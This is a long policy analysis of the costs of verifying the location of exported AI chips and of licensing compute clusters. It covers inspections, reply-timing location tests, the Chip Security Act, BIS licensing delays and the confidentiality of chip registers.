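The main disruption comes from physically inspecting the hardware. Inspectors can read serial numbers over the network without stopping any work, but a dishonest operator could alter the software that reports them. Reading the label on a chip may require shutting down a server and opening it. Training software usually synchronizes all the chips in a run, so removing one server can pause the whole run. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, an hour's pause on 10,000 chips costs $25,000, which is more than the rest of the visit costs.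 Inspectors could avoid most of this cost by opening only a few servers, during scheduled maintenance.

The Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording doesn't require random or short-notice visits. With enough warning, an operator could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived, or borrow chips to replace ones that had gone to China, although a check of serial numbers should expose the substitution. Short-notice visits are harder to cheat but cost hosts more, because hosts can't plan maintenance around them.

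Audits abroad would cost more than this example suggests, because inspectors would travel farther and might need the host government's consent. But some of the work already happens. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. A government that accepted those checks would add less cost, but it would be relying on a company to police its own customers.

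### Timing a chip's replies

A location test relies on signals taking time to travel. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 125 miles per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 125 miles away. An operator can make a chip look more distant by delaying its reply, but not closer, because the operator can't speed up the signal. The signature shows that the reply came from the right chip, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

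A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or only that the network is busy, so the servers have to be close to the data centers they check. Covering more regions therefore requires more servers. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) estimates that a network of these servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

That figure covers only the servers. Someone also has to write and maintain the software on the chips, install it in each data center and find out why some chips stop responding. Many will do so for harmless reasons such as repairs, power cuts and network faults. If 1,000 out of a million chips failed a test each month, staff would have 12,000 cases a year to investigate. At half an hour each and $118 an hour, that would cost about $708,000 a year, so investigating false alarms would soon cost more than the servers. The June version of the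 Chip Security Act would let Commerce require reports of failed checks, but only after owners have had reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

The test is also imprecise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of a third of a millisecond in the round trip shifts the result by that much. This accuracy is usually enough to show that a chip isn't in mainland China. But the test can't reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, so an ownership register that lists exact addresses would still need audits. The test also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when a company rents it out.

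Nvidia already offers a free tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. It estimates a chip's location from server data and reply times, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no start date. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, which is about as many as a single cluster of H100s at the 10^20 threshold would contain.

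Older chips are a problem for a register that relies on this method. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which include the GB300 but not the H100. A government could still time replies from an H100, but it would be less sure which device had answered. Audits would have to fill this gap, which will shrink as owners retire their H100s.

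The price of the tool is unlikely to be owners' main concern. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server maker International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. He called the broader set of new export rules time-consuming and said that even customers who had passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. His company needs those approvals, so his willingness doesn't show how firms would react to a location test that brought them no benefit.

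O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that location tests could have a large benefit. Chip owners could cheaply prove that they still had their chips, and governments might then feel less need to extend export controls to more countries. If so, the tests would save some firms more than they cost. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments would probably need very high confidence in the tests before relaxing existing controls.

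### Features built into future chips

Chip makers could also add circuits that count a chip's operations or stop it from working without a valid license. These would reveal or control how owners use a chip, which a location test can't do. The circuits would take up little space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks per chip, each containing fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. If the price of a $25,000 chip rose in proportion, the buyer would pay $125 more. Manufacturing cost would rise by less, since an AI chip sells for far more than it costs to make.

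Engineering is a fixed cost, so the cost per chip depends on how many chips are sold. If 100 engineers worked for three years at $500,000 a year each (invented figures), the project would cost $150 million, or $30 per chip across five million chips. A small chip maker that sold 50,000 chips would have to recover $3,000 on each.

A loss of speed could cost far more than either. In another design that Ansari describes, a separate security processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip. In a cluster with $2.5 billion worth of chips, a 1 percent slowdown would waste $25 million of hardware. Any cost estimate for this design will therefore be unreliable until someone builds and tests a prototype.

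None of this would help with chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, a government could start relying on the feature between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Until then it would have to pay for another method. Adapting the performance counters that H100s already contain would be cheaper, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheater, because engineers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through the chip's firmware.

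### What chip makers say

Chip makers have said more about feasibility than about cost. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reported. Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical. Still, two weeks later Nvidia made its own location tool compulsory for some customers, which supports his account, at least for newer chips.

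Neither statement includes a price. The association's word "untested" raises a fair point about reliability, because a tool that works on 100,000 chips whose owners chose to install it may fail more often on millions of chips whose owners did not.

Nvidia's firmest public objection is about trust. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This objection applies most directly to features that can disable a chip. A program that only reports location is less intrusive, but a foreign customer may still dislike sending data to an American company for audits by the American government. If the customer buys elsewhere, the chip maker loses revenue, and that loss would not appear in an engineering budget.

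### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act became more flexible and its likely cost harder to predict as it moved through Congress. The original bill, introduced in May 2025, gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. A July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) extended the deadline to one year and listed four acceptable kinds of mechanism: on-site audits or inventories, periodic certifications by American companies, location tests that use trusted servers, and other methods that Commerce finds reliable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026.

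In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It kept the four options and would let Commerce choose different ones for different regions and companies. Depending on that choice, an exporter could pay a few thousand dollars for a sworn statement or about $20,000 for each site it had to audit. The amendment wouldn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to chips, so it wouldn't force chip makers to pay for new hardware.

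The June text would also require Commerce to report to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs within 210 days of the act becoming law, and to propose rules within 270 days. Within two years, Commerce would also begin annual assessments of possible improvements, covering effects on chip performance, new security weaknesses and the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. The last of these is especially useful, because even an inexpensive check has little value if defeating it costs less. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other conditions, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

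Another provision would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which would amount to an ownership register for exported chips only.

As of December 4, Congress hadn't passed the defense bill that would include the act, but Faisal notes that it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The final wording, including the part on the cost study, could differ from the June text.

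### What the official estimate leaves out

On May 1, 2026, CBO estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees under the committee's version. At $240,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year and, allowing for a partial first year, $12 million from 2026 through 2031. They would write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress, but CBO didn't list on-site inspections among their tasks. In the audit example, visiting 500 sites a year would take 21 inspectors, about twice the staff CBO expected BIS to add for all its work under the act.

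CBO also said that the act's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, CBO tells Congress whether the new duties in a bill would cost the private sector more than a set threshold, which was $214 million in 2026. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what companies would spend, which could be $1 million or $200 million a year.

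CBO's estimate also covers only a small part of the private cost, because of how the law defines a mandate. An exporter of advanced AI chips already needs a license, and BIS doesn't have to grant one. CBO therefore treats any new license condition as a term of getting permission, not a mandate, even if every exporter has to meet it to stay in business. The only private mandate CBO found was a duty to give Commerce information on request, which would fall on companies that make, sell or transfer the chips but don't need a license. CBO expected these companies to have the information readily available.

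As a result, the estimate leaves out most of what exporters would spend. Suppose Commerce required them to pay for annual audits of 2,000 foreign sites at $20,000 each. They would spend $40 million a year, about 17 times the cost of the ten BIS employees, and none of it would count toward the $214 million. The estimate also excludes the cost of installing location software and investigating chips that fail to reply.

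A scheme's legal form can therefore change its official cost without changing what anyone pays. American companies don't need a license to own AI chips at home. If Congress required them to audit those chips, CBO would probably have to count the expense as the cost of a mandate. A domestic ownership register could then look much more expensive than the Chip Security Act, even if both required the same work.

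## What a license adds: applications, waiting and conditions

A cluster license burdens a firm more than a register or a reporting rule does, because the firm can't go ahead until officials decide. The firm has to prepare an application, wait for an answer that may be no, and meet any conditions attached to the license.

Filling in the form is the smallest cost of a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a November rule on a different subject, gives the burden of the agency's standard export license application as 29.7 minutes. At the hourly rates in BIS's cloud proposal, that is $58 to $78 per application. Half an hour is enough to enter facts the firm already has, but gathering the facts can take far longer. If a data-center operator had to trace the owners of 300 foreign customers and spent two hours on each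 (both invented figures), the work would cost about $71,000.

Many applicants also pay for outside help. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 American technology exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Forty percent said they had hired consultants or lawyers to help get licenses. Several had chosen law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood.

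### What a month of waiting costs

Suppose a firm builds a cluster of 100,000 chips at $40,000 each. The chips cost $4 billion. If the firm writes them off evenly over five years, they lose about $67 million in value every month, or $2.2 million a day, whether or not they are running:

cost of waiting = (number of chips × price per chip ÷ 60 months) × months idle

Three idle months would cost $200 million, more than BIS's highest estimate of what its customer-identification proposal would cost the whole American cloud industry in a year.

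The true loss is probably higher than $67 million a month. The firm also has $4 billion tied up in the chips, which at an assumed 8 percent a year costs another $27 million a month. Chips tend to lose value fastest when a newer chip comes out, so writing them off in equal monthly amounts understates the loss for a firm kept waiting just before a launch. Another way to measure the loss is by the rent the chips could have earned. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips would bring in about $183 million a month, less the cost of electricity and staff to run them. That rent has to cover the chips' lost value, so adding it to the write-offs would count the same loss twice.

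All of this applies only to chips the firm has bought but can't use. If the firm has to wait before it orders chips, it loses the profit from an earlier start, but it can use its money elsewhere in the meantime and may get a newer model for the same price.

### When the wait costs nothing

Large data centers often take a year or more to build. If the firm applies when construction starts and officials answer within two months, it has its license ten months before it needs it, and the review adds no delay at all. In general:

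months idle = months of review − months between applying and being ready to run (or zero, if that is negative)

Whether a firm can apply that early depends first on which step needs permission. If the firm needs a license only to operate the cluster, the review can run alongside construction. If it needs one to start building, the review can overlap only with planning, financing and local permits. A license to buy chips falls in between. Capacity's *Washington* (2026), a trade-press article, notes that buyers already wait months for high-end chips, and that a review could lengthen the wait. The review would add to the wait if buyers needed a license to place an order, but not if they could order first and show the license at delivery.

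The timing of the review also depends on what the application requires. A firm can state a site and a maximum amount of computing power a year ahead, but it can't give serial numbers until the chips arrive. Requiring them in the application would push the whole review to the end of the project. Making firms reapply whenever they changed chip models would have much the same effect.

Some projects involve almost no construction. A firm might link two clusters that are already running, or add a few racks to a hall with spare power. A cloud company might take on a customer whose use needs a license. In these cases nearly every day of review delays the project by a day, although the firm may be able to use the equipment for other work while it waits.

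### How long BIS takes

BIS's export licensing is the closest thing to a track record. By law, BIS has nine days to do an initial review of an application. It may then refer the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to respond. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and then, if necessary, to a higher one. BIS must decide the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, but a few kinds of delay don't count toward the limit, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

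The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* says the agency processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average, despite a 43-day government shutdown. The report compares this with 60 days in 2024 and calls it expeditious. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), compared it with 38 days in 2023 and called it a stark increase. Both comparisons are accurate, and 22 of the 24 days added since 2023 were added in 2024.

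Exporters report much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, 56 percent of respondents said their reviews averaged more than 180 days, and 33 percent said more than 300. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed 31 firms in July. It found that 66 percent had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent had some pending for one to two years (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

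Part of the gap comes from who answered the survey. CSIS distributed it through three trade associations that want faster licensing, and about two-thirds of the respondents were semiconductor firms, whose applications are harder than most. Many of the slow cases also involve China. The median wait was 210 days for firms that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others, although there were only seven of those.

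The official average also leaves out applications that BIS has not finished. If BIS decided 80 applications in 40 days each and left 20 others undecided for a year, the published average would be 40 days. Something like this may have happened in 2025. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, cites two people familiar with the data who said that the number of processed licenses fell by roughly 25 percent that year. Another source told Bloomberg that applications fell by 15 percent. If both figures are right, unfinished cases piled up.

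BIS doesn't publish the size of its backlog, but a standard queueing formula gives a rough figure by multiplying the number of cases arriving per day by the average wait in days. With 30,500 applications a year and a 62-day wait, about 5,200 cases would be pending on a typical day, up from about 3,950 in fiscal 2023. These figures exclude cases that BIS has set aside indefinitely.

The table applies these review times to the $4 billion cluster, counting only the chips' lost value.

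| When the firm applies | 38-day review | 62-day review | 180-day review | 300-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year before the cluster is ready | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90 days before | $0 | $0 | $197 million | $460 million |
| On the day it is ready | $83 million | $136 million | $394 million | $657 million |

A long review costs firms little if it always takes the same time, because they can apply earlier, but an unpredictable review costs more. If one review in ten ran three months late and the rest finished on time, the average loss would be $20 million per cluster, and no firm would know in advance whether its own review would be late. In the CSIS survey, 85 percent of respondents said they now allow for licensing delays when they plan sales.

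### Whether more staff would help

The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. Transport Topics reports that headcount has fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the unit that writes rules and handles licenses have left, including at least 15 licensing officers. BIS's budget rose by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement.

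A House bill, H.R. 7003, would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at higher pay. CBO's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) puts the cost at $45 million from 2026 through 2031, and about $390,000 per expert per year including benefits and operating expenses. The example cluster loses $45 million in value in three weeks, so the experts would cover their cost if they saved one such cluster three weeks of idle time over the six years.

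The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of staff causes the delay. Headcount fell by about a fifth, but applications fell too, so the number of applications per employee changed little. Transport Topics also describes a bottleneck at the top of BIS. Several people familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, though another person familiar with its operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog. Several firms in the CSIS survey said that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for policy guidance, and hiring more experts would not speed up applications that need only final approval.

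A domestic cluster license would need its own experts. If each firm filed two applications a year and each application took 20 days of an expert's time (both figures are invented), the 25 firms assumed to exceed the 10^20 threshold would file 50 applications, which would take about four experts and cost $1.6 million a year. A thousand firms above 12 million TPP would file 2,000, which would take 167 experts and cost $65 million a year. The 25 experts in H.R. 7003 could handle 300 such applications a year if they did nothing else.

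### Refusals and conditions

BIS rarely denies an application. In fiscal 2023, it denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications and approved 85 percent, Marine Link reports. It presumably returned most of the remaining 13 percent without a decision. A firm whose application is returned has to fix it and rejoin the queue, which can delay the firm as much as a long review.

Refusal matters most to a firm that builds while it waits for a license. If the owner of the example cluster had to resell its chips at a 20 percent loss, it would lose $800 million. With a 2 percent chance of refusal, the expected loss is $16 million. The firm could avoid this risk by waiting for the license before ordering chips, but then the review would no longer overlap with construction.

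The 2 percent figure is a weak guide to the future because refusals depend on policy. According to BIS's annual report, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms. In the last nine months of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones. An applicant for a cluster license would have to allow for a similar policy change during the five years it planned to use its chips, especially if the license came up for renewal.

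Conditions can cost more than the wait because they last. The licenses that let Nvidia and Cerebras ship chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware. BIS therefore had to negotiate each case separately, which also takes officials' time. Such a condition costs less than the sum invested, because the investor still owns what it bought. If a buyer had to put $4 billion into projects that earned two percentage points less than its best alternative, it would lose $80 million a year. A condition on use that kept a tenth of the example cluster's chips idle would also cost $80 million a year, because the cluster loses $800 million in value each year.

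### The November 2026 rule

The newest license requirement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an example of these costs. It took effect on November 19, the day it was published, and BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027. In its press release, BIS credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS will process the applications.

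Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, and export law allowed it. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule works around that position by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, about 200 GB300s. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks.

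The duty continues after delivery. If a data center later starts to serve such customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license then. In this situation, review can't overlap with construction, because the building is finished and the customer is waiting.

Data centers that already served these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". An operator whose application took the 2025 average of 62 days would have to file by December 17, four weeks after the rule appeared. If reviews take 180 days, as many exporters say they do, even an operator that applied on the first day would miss the deadline.

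Some operators will spend money to avoid needing a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several linked sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. Chips are harder to keep busy in separate pools. If splitting 10,000 chips left an extra 5 percent of them idle, the operator would waste about $4 million a year at $40,000 per chip.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there. Customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one order the same chips for neighboring sites. The Malaysian company's supplier has to wait for a license, while the American company's supplier only files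 a report. If the chips sat in a warehouse for 62 days, each would lose about $1,360 in value, or 3.4 percent of its price. A supplier with a long list of buyers would probably sell the chips to someone else, and the Malaysian company would open late. A year of delivery dates from these five countries would be better evidence of what waiting costs than any survey.

### The March 2026 draft

Eight months earlier, the Commerce Department had considered a much broader license. Existing controls covered about 40 countries, but the draft would have required approval to export AI chips to almost every country, with three tiers of requirements based on the size of the order. The press reported on the draft on March 5, and the White House budget office listed it as withdrawn on March 13. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reconstructs the tiers from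 those press reports.

| Order size | Main requirements | Value at $40,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Simplified review | Up to $40 million |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Government clearance before applying for a license; possible site visits and disclosure of business plans | $40 million to $8 billion |
| More than 200,000 for one owner | Security assurances from the host government and matching investment in American AI | More than $8 billion |

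Scaling the requirements with order size makes sense because the fixed cost of a review is a larger share of a small order's cost. The weakness is the jump in requirements between tiers. A buyer that wanted 1,100 chips would have had a strong reason to order 1,000, or to place two orders through different companies, and officials would then have had to work out which orders belonged together.

The middle tier would also have made buyers wait twice, once for clearance and once for the license. If each step took 62 days, the owner of an idle 100,000-chip cluster would lose $272 million over the 124 days. Fudan University's analysis describes the draft as an American attempt to gain leverage over other countries' data centers, though some of the monitoring it describes is inferred from older rules. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, also said the worldwide scope raised concerns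 that the government would use licenses to bargain with allies.

### From export licenses to domestic clusters

The November rule and the March draft are both export controls. BIS's main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. Requiring a license for an American firm's cluster in the United States would almost certainly take a new law.

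Licensing clusters would bring the same administrative problems. Officials would still send back incomplete applications, a few hard cases would still take far longer than average, and work would still stop when funding lapsed. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that during the 2025 shutdown, BIS gave priority to applications urgently needed for national security or to protect life and property. An ordinary commercial cluster would have had low priority. Leaving the example cluster idle for the shutdown's 43 days would have cost its owner $94 million. Officials would also still be tempted to attach unrelated conditions, since they could ask for a lot in return for approving a $4 billion project.

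Waiting times for export licenses are a weaker guide to how long a domestic license would take. Export reviewers have to judge a foreign buyer they may know little about, and some applications become entangled in trade talks with China. A domestic reviewer would deal with a known company at a site an inspector could drive to. There would also be far fewer applications than the 30,500 that BIS handled in 2025. But BIS has decades of practice in judging exports, while nobody has agreed on what would make a domestic cluster unacceptable, so the first domestic reviews could be slow even with few applicants.

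The timing also differs, because exporters often apply when their goods are finished or nearly so, while a company planning a new cluster has a year or more to get an answer. In the CSIS survey, 42 percent of firms said delays had left them paying to hold inventory. Multiplying BIS's average wait by $67 million a month would therefore overstate the cost of licensing new clusters, though it would be about right for expansions that are ready to switch on.

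### How to make a license cheaper

A deadline limits waiting only if something happens when officials miss it. BIS's 90-day limit hasn't prevented long waits, partly because an applicant gains nothing when the limit passes. If applications were approved automatically after 90 days, the owner of the example cluster would know that applying three months early was enough. Officials could get around this by asking a question on day 89 to stop the clock, or by refusing any application they hadn't finished reviewing. Automatic approval could also let a dangerous project through during a government shutdown. A law could reduce these problems by allowing one extension, for a fixed time and with written reasons.

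A general license requires no application. The government publishes conditions, and any firm that meets them may proceed, usually after sending a notice. The exclusion for American companies in the November rule works roughly this way. If 900 of the 1,000 firms above 12 million TPP qualified for a general license, the number of applications in the earlier example would fall from 2,000 to 200 a year, and the cost of reviewing them from $65 million to $6.5 million. But officials could no longer examine those 900 firms' plans in advance, so the conditions would have to be clear enough for a firm's own lawyers to apply.

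The government can also approve the operator instead of each purchase. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a Data Center Validated End-User program for exports, which lets approved operators receive chips and other data center equipment without a separate license for each shipment. If cluster licenses worked the same way, a cloud company that expanded every month would go through one long review instead of a short one each month, and could switch on each expansion as soon as it was ready. The first review would be demanding, which favors companies that build often. Officials would also need periodic reports from approved operators to learn what they had built.

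Publishing better figures would cost very little. H.R. 8289, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require BIS to report how many applications are on hold and the average and median processing times, counted from the day a firm first applies. Firms could use those numbers to decide how early to file.

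## Commercial secrets in the records

A single leak could cost companies more than all the paperwork. How much more depends mainly on what the records contain.

### What each field gives away

A company's chip count shows how large a model it can train and how soon. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a rival that knew the count could estimate the largest model the company could finish in a quarter. Investors would care more about the industry total, since a monthly sales register would show Nvidia's sales before the company announced its earnings. Nvidia already publishes its data-center revenue every quarter, and developers often announce their largest clusters, but few companies publish exact counts by chip model.

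The site field is most useful to spies and saboteurs, who learn from it which building to watch and whose employees to approach. A rival could also check the local power supply to judge how far the site can grow. The field adds little for the largest American sites, because Epoch AI estimates their size from building permits, company statements and satellite images that show cooling equipment. A few thousand chips in a rented hall that several companies share are much harder to spot from above.

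The owner's name is usually public at a large site, but the chips sometimes belong to a separate company that borrowed money to buy them. The record could then reveal which investors would lose money if the chips fell in value. Listed companies disclose much of this in their filings, while private companies disclose little.

Customer names would help a competing cloud firm decide whom to approach and what size of contract to offer. They would also show an AI developer's rivals how much computing power it rents and whether it depends on one supplier. Companies announce their biggest deals, but most smaller contracts stay private.

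Planned purchases are more sensitive because others can still act on them. A supplier that knows a buyer needs 100,000 chips by June can hold out for a higher price, and a rival can reserve the supply first. Listed companies forecast their total capital spending but rarely say how many chips they will install at each site.

Training plans could reveal when a developer expects to finish its next model, how large it will be and where the finished weights will be stored. Developers publish very little of this in advance. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the plans would learn when and where to try to steal the weights.

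Fields reveal more in combination. For example, adding the customer's name to a site and chip count shows what one developer can do there. Most of these facts also lose value quickly. A purchase plan is nearly worthless once the chips arrive, and a two-year-old chip count reveals little about a company that has since tripled its capacity.

To enforce a halt, officials would need to know how many chips exist, where they are and who controls them. At the largest sites, outsiders can already work out much of this. Training plans are the most sensitive information in the records, but they add little if every large run has to stop. They would be more useful if the government wanted to stop some runs and allow others.

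### Lawful disclosure

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019, the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for each store's food-stamp sales. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An unpublished chip count would probably qualify, but a site that the company had publicized in a press release would not.

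Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally have to warn a company before releasing information that it has marked as confidential. The company can then object or sue. A request can therefore cost the company money even if the agency releases nothing. If responding took a lawyer 20 hours (an invented figure), it would cost $3,140 at the rate BIS used in its cloud proposal. The exemptions don't apply to Congress, so a committee could obtain the records and publish them.

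Cluster reports collected under the Defense Production Act would have extra protection. Section 705 of the act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) bars anyone from publishing or disclosing information that the president deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Willful violators face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

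However, the president may release the information after determining that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The section doesn't require a court order or advance notice to the company. During a halt, a president could plausibly use this power to give cluster locations to allied governments, or to publish the names of companies that had refused to stop. Companies have to allow for that possibility when they file reports in peacetime.

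The penalty is also weak. It doesn't cover carelessness, and the maximum fine of $10,000 is small compared with what a trader could make by using a chip maker's unpublished sales figures. A pending bill would raise the maximum to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

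Section 705 could also expire. Most of the act ends unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed from October into November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions with no expiration date, and section 705 isn't among them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of a stopgap spending bill, would move the act's expiration from September 30 to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the president signed the stopgap on September 2.

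After a lapse, prosecutors could still charge someone for an earlier disclosure, because the act preserves such cases. It is less clear whether they could charge someone who disclosed the same records after the lapse. The fourth exemption would remain, as would the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization. Still, a registry meant to last for decades would need its own confidentiality clause that doesn't expire.

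### Leaks and theft

The closest precedent for a stolen sales register is the 2016 break-in at EDGAR, the system American companies use to file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hackers took earnings reports that companies had submitted but not yet published and passed them to traders. In January 2019 the SEC said the traders had acted on at least 157 reports and made at least $4.1 million. The agency had detected the intrusion in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen information.

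A much larger theft took place at the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal government's civilian workforce. In 2015 it announced that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of about 5.6 million. The agency's director resigned, and the government signed a roughly $133 million contract for identity protection. The theft of a chip register of the same size would probably do less lasting damage, because fingerprints stay valuable for a lifetime. But both thefts show that a single breach can expose information on everyone in a government database.

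In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the emails of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also runs on outdated computer systems.

Such attacks now take less human work because of AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Models have become far more capable since then, so break-in rates from earlier decades probably understate the risk to a register that opens in 2027.

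### Use for another purpose

A government can hurt a company with the records it collects from that company, even if it never leaks them. A state tax office could compare a cluster report with the company's property tax return. An antitrust agency could use customer records in a merger case, and a trade official who knew a company's purchase plans could bargain harder over a license.

Section 705 gives limited protection because it restricts publishing and disclosing information but not how the government uses it. It also leaves unclear whether giving a record to another agency counts as disclosure. Congress once set a clearer rule for price-control records. According to notes in the U.S. Code, from 1953 to 1992 officials couldn't disclose unpublished records of the Office of Price Stabilization even to another federal agency, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department.

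Ball, a policy researcher who favors private oversight of AI developers, thinks companies will withhold information if they expect an aggressive regulator, or another agency that might gain access, to use it against them. He would rather companies give sensitive information to a neutral private body, and cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already helps developers share safety information.

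Not every such use is a cost to the public. If a company has to pay property tax it already owed, the state gains what the company loses. The public cost comes from companies' defensive reactions, such as giving vaguer answers and spending more hours with lawyers. A law could reduce that cost by listing the permitted uses of the register and barring its records as evidence in unrelated cases, though this would also protect companies that had broken other laws.

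### Objections to collecting cloud customers' data

The most detailed privacy complaints responded to the Commerce Department's proposal that cloud firms identify their foreign customers. Firms would have to check every customer to find the foreign ones, which the i2Coalition described as "casting wide dragnets for personal information". The coalition said the government shouldn't, in effect, make people get a license to use the internet.

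The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud firms, raised the same problem in April 2024. It said firms would have to keep Americans' details in case of an audit, and that these records would become a new target for foreign adversaries. It also warned that foreign governments might demand the records that resellers in their countries would have to keep. It was especially worried about journalists, dissidents and human rights workers. In Europe, cloud firms would also have to reconcile the rule with data protection law, which bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need.

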